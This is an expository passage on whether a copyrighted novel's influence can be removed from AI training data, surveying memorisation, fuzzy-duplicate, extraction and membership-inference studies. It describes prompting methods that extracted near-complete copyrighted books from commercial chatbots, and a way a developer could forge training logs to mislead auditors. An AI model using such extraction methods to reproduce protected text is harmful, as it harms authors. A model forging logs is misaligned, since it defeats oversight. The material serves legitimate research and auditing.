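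Adobe replied that its moderators check every submission for trademarks, logos, recognisable characters and references to artists' names. These checks would probably catch Mickey Mouse, but they seem much less likely to catch a close imitation of a little-known illustrator's picture, because a moderator would have to know the original. The reporting shows that a protected image could have reached Firefly this way and that Adobe hadn't recorded which generators were involved, but it doesn't show that any particular image did.

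Rebecca Tushnet, who teaches copyright and advertising law at Harvard, told Bloomberg that AI-generated training images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024). But she thought they undermined the claim that Firefly was unlike its competitors. A scrub has to meet a stricter test than commercial safety, because a single image derived from the target work is enough to give the model access to that work.

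The practice has continued. In a contributor FAQ updated in September 2026, Adobe lists "generative AI content" among the material it considered for training Firefly between June 2025 and June 2026. It pays contributors a bonus but does not let them opt out. On its page of commitments to creators, Adobe still promises to train only on content it has the rights or permission to use. Both statements can be true, because a contributor can give Adobe permission to use a Midjourney image without knowing which works Midjourney relied on to make it.

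Official disclosures don't fill this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Firefly Image Model 5, which Adobe trained on more than a billion images. On the summary form, developers report synthetic data that they created or commissioned, and Adobe names two of its own models. AI-generated pictures from stock contributors don't fit that description. They would presumably count as licensed data, and developers don't have to report on the form how licensed pictures were made.

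### Asking suppliers for better records

Cohen suggests that a developer who licenses data could require the supplier to list each item's copyright dependencies. A publisher could do this fairly easily for its own translations and adaptations, but a forum's owner couldn't, because the people who posted the chapters never said where the text came from. For AI-generated items, the supplier would need to know what the generating model was trained on, and few could find out.

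Even incomplete records would make a search easier. In the earlier example, a detector wrongly flagged about a million out of a billion documents, which would take one reviewer eight years to check. If a licence filter kept a fifth of the documents, roughly the share of files that The Stack's filter kept, the same detector would wrongly flag about 200,000, and the reviewer could finish in less than two years. The developer could also skip any document reliably dated to before the novel. It would still have to search the openly licensed reviews, fan encyclopedias and AI-written study guides, where the novel's expression is most likely to turn up.

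## What can a model still reproduce after the work is removed?

If a developer removes everything it can find of *Nine Winters Ashore* and trains a new model, whether that model can still produce parts of the book depends mostly on what the search missed. Researchers have tested this on a small scale by deleting short passages from a corpus, training again, and checking whether the new model can complete them. The model still completed about 40% of the passages when they deleted only exact copies, but about 1% when they deleted every stretch of text that shared five tokens in a row with a passage. Most of that 1% was predictable text such as times tables and alphabetical lists.

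### Deleting passages and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, ran this test on models with the same design as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The models had between 304 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For each size:

1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.
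2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every document in the corpus and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters had memorised 151,598 of these 50-token passages.
3. They moved a 50-token window through the corpus and deleted the text in it whenever it matched a memorised passage. In the mildest version all 50 tokens had to match, while in the stricter versions a shared run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens was enough.
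4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test.

For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| What they deleted | Share of corpus kept | Passages still completed | Examples of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches of 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% | The Sixth Amendment, a definition of dyslexia |
| Text sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% | Another clause of the Constitution, standard website text |
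| Text sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% | Repeated page titles, the alphabet |
| Text sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69% | 1.1% | The ten times table, lists of U.S. states and presidents |

The other sizes gave similar results. Exact removal left between 40% and 48% of the passages, and the strictest rule left between 1.0% and 1.8%.

The Sixth Amendment shows why exact removal did so little. The corpus contained other versions of it, including one with dots in place of the words "speedy and public" and another with a missing comma and a lowercase "s" in "State". Anyone would recognise both, but neither matched the deleted passage on all 50 tokens. Liu and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of only six randomly chosen passages that the model could still reproduce after removal, because the search takes a lot of computation. They found near-duplicates of all six.

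Under stricter filters, more of the surviving passages were patterns that a model can continue without having seen that particular text. Some were page titles that repeated themselves, so the prompt already contained the answer. To check this impression, the researchers gave the surviving passages to the original GPT-2 and to a model trained on a different part of FineWeb-Edu. If those models could also complete a passage, it was probably predictable. The researchers also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick out the patterns. In all three checks, patterns made up a larger share of the surviving passages when the filters were stricter.

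Among the texts that models still reproduced after removal, Liu and colleagues found none that a model seemed to have composed creatively, without similar text or an obvious pattern to work from. They inspected only a sample, and the models were tiny by current standards, but the finding is consistent with the very low odds of matching a book's exact wording by chance. When a retrained model still produces a plaintiff's paragraph, a near-duplicate in the training data is therefore a much more likely explanation than independent creation.

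### Which survivors copyright covers

No one owns the times table, the list of presidents or the text of the Constitution, so a retrained model that still produces them isn't reproducing anyone's protected expression. But after exact removal, the model could also still complete the definition of dyslexia and some advertising copy for a medical reference site, both of which someone had written. The completions were only about 20 words long, which may be too little to infringe, but near-duplicates could preserve a page of a novel in the same way.

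If the new model produces Ishbel's dialogue, the developer should look for a copy of the film script that it missed. The developer has no reason to search if the model writes about a seal-woman who longs for the sea or numbers its chapters from one to thirty.

The 40% figure measures how badly an exact search performs, not how well a complete scrub would, and it is not an estimate for novels. The passages were the openings of web pages that a model had already memorised, and many were standard phrases that a site repeats on every page with a different name filled in. The filter also deleted only 50 tokens at a time and kept the rest of each document, whereas Cohen's scrub deletes whole items, including all the near-duplicates.

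The 5-token rule comes closer to scrubbing the wording completely, but it deleted 31% of the corpus. It would delete less for one novel, which has about 100,000 five-word runs, compared with up to seven million five-token runs in the memorised passages. Common phrases such as "at the end of the" would still cause deletions throughout the corpus.

### Copies with mistakes in them

Text searches tend to miss altered copies, so it matters how much a model learns from them. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye measured this in *Mosaic Memory* (2024) using artificial passages of 100 tokens. They inserted ten copies of a different passage into each of 100 public-domain books, then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They scored how well the model's token probabilities distinguished the inserted passages from 100 new ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

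| Copies of the passage in its book | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| One exact copy and nine with 8 tokens changed | 0.84 |
| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| One exact copy | 0.59 |

Nine copies with four errors each left almost as strong a trace as nine perfect copies. When each copy had eight changes, the longest run shared by any two copies averaged 42 tokens, so a search for 50-token matches would usually find none of them.

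Shilov and colleagues call altered copies like these "fuzzy duplicates". In a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), they worked out how much of an exact copy each kind is worth. They trained four small models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI on altered copies, and calculated how many exact copies would have made the passage equally easy to detect. They tested all four models on the replacements in the first two rows below, and one of them on the other changes:

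| Change to a 100-token passage | Worth of each altered copy (exact copy = 1) |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Pieces reordered, reversing 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| 20-token pieces scattered separately through the corpus | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

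By this measure, ten forum posts of the same chapter, each with one token in ten wrong, would have as much effect as six perfect copies. Altered copies also made it easier, to a similar degree, to get a model to output the original passage.

Book reviews can leave scattered pieces of a novel in the training data. If five critics each quote a different sentence from the same page, a model may learn a good part of that page even though no single review contains it. A developer that kept reviews because each quotation was short could let in more of the novel than it expected.

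Altered copies are common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues examined 2,000 passages that each occurred between 32 and 1,024 times in The Pile, a large text collection often used for training. Almost 30% had at least one other version with no more than four of 100 tokens changed. For 10% of the passages, these versions outnumbered the exact copies. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers looked for altered versions only among passages that were themselves repeated.

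The 2026 study examined SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens from which its makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. The researchers chose 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the corpus for altered versions. From this sample, they estimated that the whole corpus contained, for the average passage, about 4,000 altered versions within 14 edits of the original and more than 20,000 within 50. Deleting every version that shared 50 tokens in a row with the original would still leave an average of about 2,500 versions per passage within 20 edits.

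Many of these versions come from templates. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, are almost identical except for the name and a few details. A novel will rarely have thousands of altered versions, unless it is so famous that people quote it from memory. But the method that left 2,500 versions in place is commonly used to remove duplicates, and a developer could easily rely on it for a scrub.

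Liu and colleagues showed that a model can learn a text from fragments and damaged versions that share no long n-gram with it. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on many such versions of a short text that was too recent for the models to have seen. Several models then reproduced the text almost perfectly, some word for word, and larger models generally did better. So a developer could truthfully report that no passage in the corpus matches a protected novel for more than a few words in a row, and still have a model that recites part of it.

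The researchers made every damaged version from the original text, so under Cohen's definition all of them derive from it and a complete scrub would delete them. In their retraining experiments, they also found no natural collection of web pages from which a model learned a text this way.

### How many copies it takes

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the best controlled evidence of how much harm a missed copy does. The researchers trained pairs of models that differ only in whether certain texts were inserted into the training data. These texts included passages from old books, biographies and test questions, each added between 1 and 256 times. Before training, the researchers deleted 7,540 documents that matched any of these texts, so the model without insertions is close to a clean-room model for all of them. They trained pairs at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion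 parameters, and trained each size on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

For the larger model and the larger corpus, this is how well the best of four methods could tell inserted passages from little-known books apart from passages that the researchers had held back:

| Times inserted | Detection score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

A model trained on 500 billion tokens shows almost no detectable trace of a text that appeared once, but obvious signs of one that appeared 64 times. Corpus size and model size also matter. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised nearly every kind of text more strongly when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus a fifth of the size, and the 1-billion-parameter models memorised less at any given number of copies. The order of the data also had a large effect. When Wei and colleagues inserted the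 texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When they inserted the texts only during the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the texts were spread throughout training.

A developer that misses one scan of the novel in an enormous corpus might well end up with a model that can't reproduce its text. That would reassure a company worried about its chatbot's output, but the model was still trained on the novel.

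How much a model seems to retain also depends on the test. When the smaller corpus contained four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on it assigned the passage a measurably higher probability than it would have without them, but was no better at continuing the passage word for word. Word-for-word continuation improved only at 16 copies. A developer that tested only for recitation would therefore miss the effect of the four copies.

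Discussion of a book may add little to a model's memory of its wording. Wei and colleagues compared passages from popular books, which other documents in the corpus discuss more, with passages from obscure ones. They expected the popular books' passages to be easier to memorise, but the 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference and the 8-billion-parameter model only a small one. If this holds generally, leaving in ordinary reviews without long quotations shouldn't do much to help a model recite the novel.

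The matched models also allow an unusually clean test of unlearning, because one model in each pair was trained without the inserted texts. Wei and colleagues took passages they had inserted 256 times and used three unlearning methods to try to remove half of them while preserving the other half. No method brought the model level with its partner on the first half without also degrading what it retained of the second. Scrubbing, by contrast, lets a developer delete one book from the training data and keep the others.

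### Paraphrases teach content more than wording

Shilov and colleagues' results suggest that leaving the chatbot's study guide in the training data would do little to help the model recite *Nine Winters Ashore*. They had three language models paraphrase their test passages, and even the most effective paraphrases were each worth only 0.34 of an exact copy for memorization. Copies with 15% of their tokens replaced at random were worth 0.43, even though the random words spoiled the meaning.

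The effect of the paraphrases seems to have come mainly from the words they kept. Those from Meta's Llama 3 shared the fewest four-token runs with the original, about 8 on average, and were worth 0.13. Those from OpenAI's GPT-4o shared about 29 and were worth 0.34. When the researchers replaced ten tokens with words that fitted the context, each copy was worth 0.65, compared with 0.54 for random words. Preserving the meaning therefore raised a copy's value a little, but keeping five more of the original tokens would have raised it more.

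This doesn't mean that a model learns nothing from a paraphrase. Wei and colleagues trained some of their models on many different rewordings of invented biographies instead of exact copies. The models could still supply a person's details with high accuracy. When the question gave only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many rewordings did better than the one trained on many exact copies. Variety seems to have helped it learn the information separately from any particular sentence. (It didn't always help. A model trained on reworded exam questions still couldn't answer the originals.)

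The two findings are compatible because one concerns wording and the other content. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning than the small models they tested did.

For most documents the distinction favours the developer, because anyone can repeat facts. But copyright does cover the events a novelist invents, as in the KinderGuides case. If several study guides stay in the corpus, the new model may be unable to quote a line of *Nine Winters Ashore* but still able to write an infringing retelling of Ishbel's story. Tests of word-for-word completion would not detect this.

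### Removal can change what else the model recites

Deleting some training text sometimes affects whether a model reproduces the text that remains. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied this with e-mail addresses. They inserted addresses from the archives of the energy company Enron into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on that text. They saved the model after every tenth of the training and gave it 25,000 prompts to see which addresses it would output.

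Over five training runs, Borkar and colleagues found 177 email addresses that the model began to reproduce only well after it had trained on them. They suspected that later text with similar names had caused this. To test this, they returned to the checkpoint before each address appeared, deleted from the next batch any text containing the names in the address, and repeated that stage of training. The model then reproduced only 10 of the 177 addresses.

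The addresses themselves were still in the earlier training data. The researchers deleted only overlapping text, such as other addresses with the same first name. Part of the effect may have come from simply changing the batch. In a smaller test with four addresses, the researchers replaced the later text with a new random selection, and the addresses came out in only about 36% of the trials. But 10 out of 177 is less than 6%, so the overlapping text probably did matter.

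A test straight after training can therefore falsely reassure a developer. The model might fail to produce a page of the novel that the scrubbing missed, then produce that page after the company fine-tunes the model on other sea stories. Nobody has run this experiment with novels, but there is a similar finding that fine-tuning a model on some books can make others extractable.

Borkar and colleagues also tried removing the addresses that a model output and fine-tuning it again from the original starting point. The new model no longer output those addresses, but it output others that the first had not. They repeated the process, and it took four rounds before the same prompts produced no new addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also caused the model to output new ones. Five models retrained on the full data output fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training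 runs don't explain the effect.

The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses a fairly high probability, so it had probably been close to reproducing them. If the same thing happens with books, a company that scrubs one novelist's work could find its next model quoting another's. The company would need to repeat its tests on all the works it is worried about, not only the one it removed.

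### What a missed item teaches

Filtering has no second line of defence against items that the search misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to build one by keeping unwanted knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete:

1. Before training, they reserved a small share of the weights in each layer.
2. When the model trained on text they had flagged for removal, only the reserved weights changed.
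3. When it trained on text they knew to be harmless, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
4. On all other text, which might include items they had missed, the model trained normally.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The hope was that missed items would also end up mostly in the reserved weights. Once those weights predict one kind of text well, training on similar text tends to change them more than the other weights, even when nothing forces it to.

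They tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unflagged and measured how well the finished model predicted Spanish. Then they worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to train on to do equally well. They define leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need / Spanish tokens missed

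When researchers missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the finished model did as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage, which is the second number divided by the first, was therefore about 0.007. For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when they missed up to 40% of the Spanish. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

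For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, since a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed. Filtering therefore doesn't reduce what the model learns from a missed item. Not every missed item does serious damage, though, as the Hubble results for single copies show.

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Articles on other subjects contain some biology, so any filter that removes whole articles misses some of it. At equal performance on general subjects, their model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It took 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same number as the model trained with that stricter filter. Training their model took about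 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

The method would be much harder to apply to *Nine Winters Ashore*. Spanish stories share a vocabulary, so it makes sense that missed ones would change the same weights. An English study guide to the novel may resemble study guides to other novels more than the novel itself, and could well change the ordinary weights instead. The researchers tested only broad subjects and small models, and measured how well the models predicted text, not what they would reproduce.

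There is also a legal difference, because the developer has to train on the flagged copies of the novel, as with DETER, so the result isn't a clean-room model. Shilov and colleagues consider it an advantage that one training run produces two models, one with the unwanted knowledge and one without it. A novelist who had asked the company to remove her work would probably object to the first model.

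### An image model trained almost without art

Style is the clearest example of what a model can still reproduce after a thorough removal, even when no copy was missed. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained an image generator on 9.1 million photographs from which they had tried to remove all art. They first deleted images whose captions contained art-related words, then used an image-recognition model to delete those that looked like art. They checked 10,000 images by hand before and after this filtering. The number showing any artwork fell from 315 to about 70, or 0.7%. Most of those showed sculptures, installations or logos, and none showed a painting.

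At that rate, about 65,000 images in the full dataset would still contain some art. The part of the model that processes prompts was also trained on ordinary text, which presumably mentions painters. But the model was trained on very few paintings, if any.

The researchers then added a small set of extra weights for each of 17 artists and trained it on 9 to 50 of that artist's paintings. They showed people three real paintings and two generated images and asked which image better matched the artist's style. People preferred the new model 76% of the time over Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator trained on about 600 million images, when Stable Diffusion was prompted with only the artist's name. They preferred the new model only 31.5% of the time over a technique that gives Stable Diffusion an example of the style to follow. A model can therefore learn to imitate a painter reasonably well without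 previous exposure to art, although such exposure still helps.

Photographs contributed much to the imitations. The researchers estimated which training images contributed most to a given output. For one picture in the style of Picasso, the top five were all Picasso paintings, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Roy Lichtenstein, the top images were ordinary photographs.

Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect an artist's style. Copyright wouldn't protect the style, so this isn't a failure of scrubbing. A painter's claim would depend on whether an output copied a particular painting, which the study didn't test. If an output did copy a painting in the small set, it would be because someone gave the model that painting after the scrub.

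A model can also learn an artist's style from images that other models generated. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) describes two ways for a model to develop its own painting styles without any human art, and warns that such images can carry human artists' styles into a training set. The Midjourney images in Firefly's training data could have done this.

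## Can anyone check that a work's influence is gone?

The developer can only partly check that a work's influence is gone, and people outside the company can hardly check at all. Suppose a developer tells a novelist that it has scrubbed her book, *Nine Winters Ashore*, and trained a new model. She knows the scrub failed if the new chatbot recites a page of the book, but she learns very little if she questions it for a week and it recites nothing. To check properly, she would need the training data, and someone would still have to judge which documents derive from her novel.

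The developer is making three claims at once, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What would support it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The novel's file is gone from the dataset | An exact search of the data the developer trained on | The developer, and anyone a court or a contract lets in |
| The derivative works are gone too | Several kinds of search, plus human judgement on doubtful items | The developer has the data, while the novelist has the translation and the script |
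| The model shows no influence from the novel | Tests on the model, compared with something known to be clean | Any user can run weak tests, but stronger ones need the model's probabilities or a second model |

An exact search quickly settles the first claim, provided the data searched are the actual training data. The second is harder to check because derivative works are hard to find. An outsider working alone can check only the third.

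### How long a match has to be

An extraction test gives a model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which a researcher supplies the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training text and looks for the other 50. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's minimum for claiming that a model memorised a text. A shorter match may just be a common phrase.

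Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured how much the length of the continuation matters. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from those data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for 10 tokens. Judging by the newer passages, it would do the same for about 1.84% of text it had never seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. For 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from one passage that turned out to be in the training data.

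The researchers turn this comparison into a general test. They score the suspect passage by how probable the model finds it, score N control passages that the model can't have seen, and calculate

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose the novelist has published another book since the model's training cutoff. If a passage from *Nine Winters Ashore* scores higher than all 999 passages from the new book, p is 0.001. It is hard to find controls, like these new passages, that resemble the suspect text in everything except having been in the training data. A newer book may differ in subject or vocabulary, or quote older works. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games* in one of the experiments, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", and the researchers had to remove such quotations.

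They also had to decide what "in the training data" means for text that survives only in altered form. Liu and colleagues, whose retraining experiments showed how much exact matching misses, had argued that no single n-gram length gives a workable definition. Cooper and colleagues define membership by closeness. A passage s is a member of the dataset D if

D contains a passage y of the same length with d(y, s) ≤ ε

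where d measures how different two passages are and ε is the difference allowed. With ε = 0, only exact copies count. If d counts edited tokens and ε is 5, most 50-token passages from the retyped chapter would count, since each has only two or three typing errors.

This definition suits extraction tests, but a scrub has to cover more. The Spanish translation and the study guide have few if any passages within five edits of the English novel, so a dataset could include both and still contain no "member" from the book. A positive result also doesn't show where the model learned the text. If the model continues one of the three paragraphs that the critic quoted, it may have learned that paragraph from a pirated copy or from the review. The novelist would do better to test pages that nobody is likely to have quoted, though a match there could still come from the fan site's scan.

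### What silence shows

Llama 3.1 was trained on *Killer Instinct*, a book in the Books3 collection. When Cooper and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version on every overlapping 50-token passage of the book, only one passage scored higher than the control book. A result like this therefore doesn't show that a book was absent from the training data.

It can be hard to get a model to reproduce even a book it has memorised well. By the same method, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored above anything in its control, but the model would be likely to reproduce only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. The researchers could detect the rest because they could read the model's probabilities, which a novelist using a chatbot can't do.

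Commercial chatbots use refusals and filters, which hide memorised text without removing it. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2025 and extracted nearly all of two copyrighted books from one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. They recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. The 4.0% is therefore a lower limit on how much of the book GPT-4.1 had memorised, and the true amount could be much higher.

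Membership inference means trying to detect training text without making the model recite it. The simplest method checks whether the model assigns a passage an unusually high probability, and more elaborate ones correct for how predictable the passage would be anyway. These tests can detect weaker traces than extraction can, but their results are easier to dispute. Liu and colleagues list several problems that others have found. Natural language is so repetitive that it can be unclear whether a text was "in" the data. Some benchmarks also compare training texts with unseen texts of a different kind, so a method can score well by telling the two kinds apart. If the unseen texts are all newer, the method may only be detecting their date. The Wikipedia comparison above also uses newer texts as controls, though this matters less when a model has to reproduce 50 tokens exactly.

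### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning on some books can make others extractable. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave the models summaries of 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. People considering lawsuits soon asked Cooper about the result, and Cooper published a detailed critique.

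The 85–90% is a coverage score. For each excerpt of 300 to 500 words, the researchers generated 100 replies and looked for runs of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book. A word in the book counted as covered if at least one of these runs included it. Cooper objects that five words is far below the usual 37, and that 100 replies per excerpt add up to about 100 times as much text as the book, which makes chance matches more likely. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no reply matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words.

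Cooper also objects that the prompts could leak the text. Each summary was about half as long as its excerpt and described events in the same order. The researchers didn't count five-word runs that also appeared in the summary, but a model can rebuild a sentence from scattered words. Suppose *Nine Winters Ashore* has the sentence "Ishbel opened the ledger and found the payment." The summary might read "Late that night Ishbel, who was alone, opened the cannery's ledger and soon found the insurance payment." A model that had never seen the novel could easily write the original eight words, and all eight would count as memorised.

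A negative control would show how often this happens. The researchers could have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ended, where any coverage must be a false positive. Their control instead fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories, and they described the result as "near-zero extraction". Cooper points out that GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* in that test. If 19.4% counts as near zero, the same score in another test can't be evidence that a model memorised a fifth of a book.

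*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* now includes two checks that bear on these objections, though it's unclear whether they were added in reply to Cooper. The first compared each of 30 books with replies to prompts about unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, against 35.2% when fine-tuning and testing used the same author and 48.5% when they used different authors. So chance alone doesn't explain the high scores. But the check doesn't measure leakage, because prompts summarising unrelated books couldn't leak names and events from the book being compared. The second check found almost no correlation between how much a summary overlapped with its excerpt and the length of the longest match the model produced. This suggests that leakage doesn't explain the longest matches, which Cooper doesn't dispute, but it doesn't settle whether leakage explains the five-word ones.

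Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction. The longest in a single reply ran to about 460 words, which is too long for a model to have assembled from a summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never matched more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 books, so a test at that stage would have suggested that it had memorized almost nothing. This is another reason not to rely on a model's failure to reproduce a work as evidence that the work's influence is gone.

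Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues also tried to trace the long matches by searching two large web corpora for the 50 longest from each book. About 90% of those over 150 words had no exact match, which seemed to suggest that the models had trained on whole books and not on quotations. When the researchers ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13% were missing from both corpora, so a novelist who relied on the exact search would have ruled out quotations too soon. That 13%, and the fact that 80 of the 81 books are in known pirate collections, still suggest that the models trained on whole books.

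Cooper also disputes that the output could replace a book. Writing the summaries and putting the fragments in order both require a copy of the book, and Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o replies cost at least $11,500, or around $140 per book. Whether the output could replace a book matters for fair use, where courts consider harm to the market. It matters less for checking a scrub, because a model that outputs one long passage nobody ever quoted already casts doubt on the developer's claim.

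A lax measure would be an unfair way to check whether the developer had removed a work's influence. Even a perfectly scrubbed model would probably score more than 11% on *Nine Winters Ashore* if tested the same way, because the prompts would supply Ishbel's name and the order of events.

### Access and similarity as games

Saha and colleagues propose a standard that would let a developer and a plaintiff use numbers to argue their sides. It consists of two games between them, using the datasets D+, which includes works that share the novel's expression, and D−, which leaves those works out.

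In the access game, the developer flips a coin and trains a model on D+ or D−. The plaintiff gets the model, the novel and D−, and has to say which dataset the developer used. A method of deciding is a valid accusation at level (α, β) if

Pr[accuse | trained on D+] ≥ α and Pr[accuse | trained on D−] ≤ β

A good method has a high α and a low β, so it catches most models trained on the novel and rarely flags a clean one. The developer instead guarantees that no method can catch more than a share α of the models trained on D+ if it wrongly flags at most a share β of clean ones.

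In the similarity game, the developer trains a model on D+ and the plaintiff tries to reconstruct the work. The plaintiff starts with background knowledge, such as a description of the plot, and succeeds if the result is within a distance η of the original. To support an accusation, the plaintiff must succeed at a rate of at least γ, and the guarantee is that no method has a success rate above γ. The background knowledge must not include the text, or the plaintiff could submit it without using the model. Someone also has to choose the distance measure.

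Differential privacy provides both guarantees. For access, α is e^ε β + δ, where ε has to cover, as a group, all the items that share the novel's expression. With ε = 5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a false-accusation rate β of 0.1%, a plaintiff can catch at most about 15% of the models trained on the novel. If β is 1%, α exceeds 100%, so the formula no longer provides a guarantee.

For Saha and colleagues, the main advantage of these definitions is that an outsider can prove a developer wrong. If the developer promises α = 15% at β = 0.1% and the plaintiff has a method that catches 40% at the same β, the promise is false. They say that near access-freeness and Cohen's definition can't be audited this way, which would let a dishonest developer overstate its protection. That seems right in practice, because near access-freeness compares the model with safe models that the plaintiff doesn't have. Under Cohen's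 definition, a developer can always answer that a user who copied wasn't blameless, and nobody can check that claim.

The games are still hard to play with a real company. The probabilities describe many training runs, but a novelist has only one finished model to test, which may have been very expensive to train. She also needs D−, which the developer can't produce until it has found everything that shares her expression. One successful attack is enough to refute a guarantee, but only a proof about the training method can confirm it, no matter how many attacks fail.

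### Planting a trap

An author can make detection easier by planting a trap, a made-up passage that appears nowhere else. Shilov and colleagues inserted such traps into public-domain books. The author generates, say, 1,000 passages by the same method, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the other 999 secret. If a model assigns the published passage a higher probability than any of the others, p is 0.001. She doesn't need to find matched controls, because only chance decided which passage she published. The trap also removes the doubt about quotations, since no reviewer would quote a nonsense passage.

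But a trap works only on data collected after the author plants it, so it can't help with a novel that has been on pirate sites for years. A single copy of the trap also leaves almost no trace in a large corpus, as the Hubble experiments showed, and repeating it many times would spoil the book for readers. The author could hide the copies in a web page's code, but a developer that removes duplicates or odd-looking text may delete them and keep the chapters around them. Slightly different versions of the trap are more likely to survive, and the work on fuzzy duplicates suggests they would still leave a trace.

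Most importantly, a trap marks only one edition. If the developer deletes the trapped e-book but misses an older scan, the trap test will find nothing even though the novel is still in the data. Translations and study guides wouldn't contain the trap either.

### Why the weights can't settle it

A developer might publish a log of every training step so that an auditor can rerun the steps and check that they lead to the same weights. A match doesn't prove what the developer trained on, because different data can produce the same weights. If a model is just the average of its training data, for example, the numbers 2, 4 and 9 give the same model as 3, 5 and 7. Both sets average 5, so nobody who sees only the 5 can tell whether 9 was in the data.

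Language models train on small batches of text, and each step changes the weights by an amount that depends on the batch's average gradient. Suppose a batch of two pages, one from the novel, has gradients of 3 and 1 for some weight. A batch of two pages from other works with gradients of 2.5 and 1.5 has the same average, so it changes that weight by the same amount. In a practice called forging, a dishonest developer could look for batches without the novel that have nearly the same average gradients as the ones containing it, and put those in the log instead. Liu and colleagues cite work by Kong and others that uses an attack on gradients to refute membership inference, which lets a developer argue that the model could have come from data without the disputed text.

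To forge a training log, someone has to match billions of the model's weights, which is much harder than matching one. But a rerun on different hardware rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so an auditor has to accept small differences, and a forger only needs to stay within that margin. A forged log wouldn't explain why a model recites 400 words of a novel, and a judge would probably believe the recitation over the log. Forgery is a bigger problem when the model recites nothing and the log is the main evidence that the novel was never in the training data.

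### What a credible audit would contain

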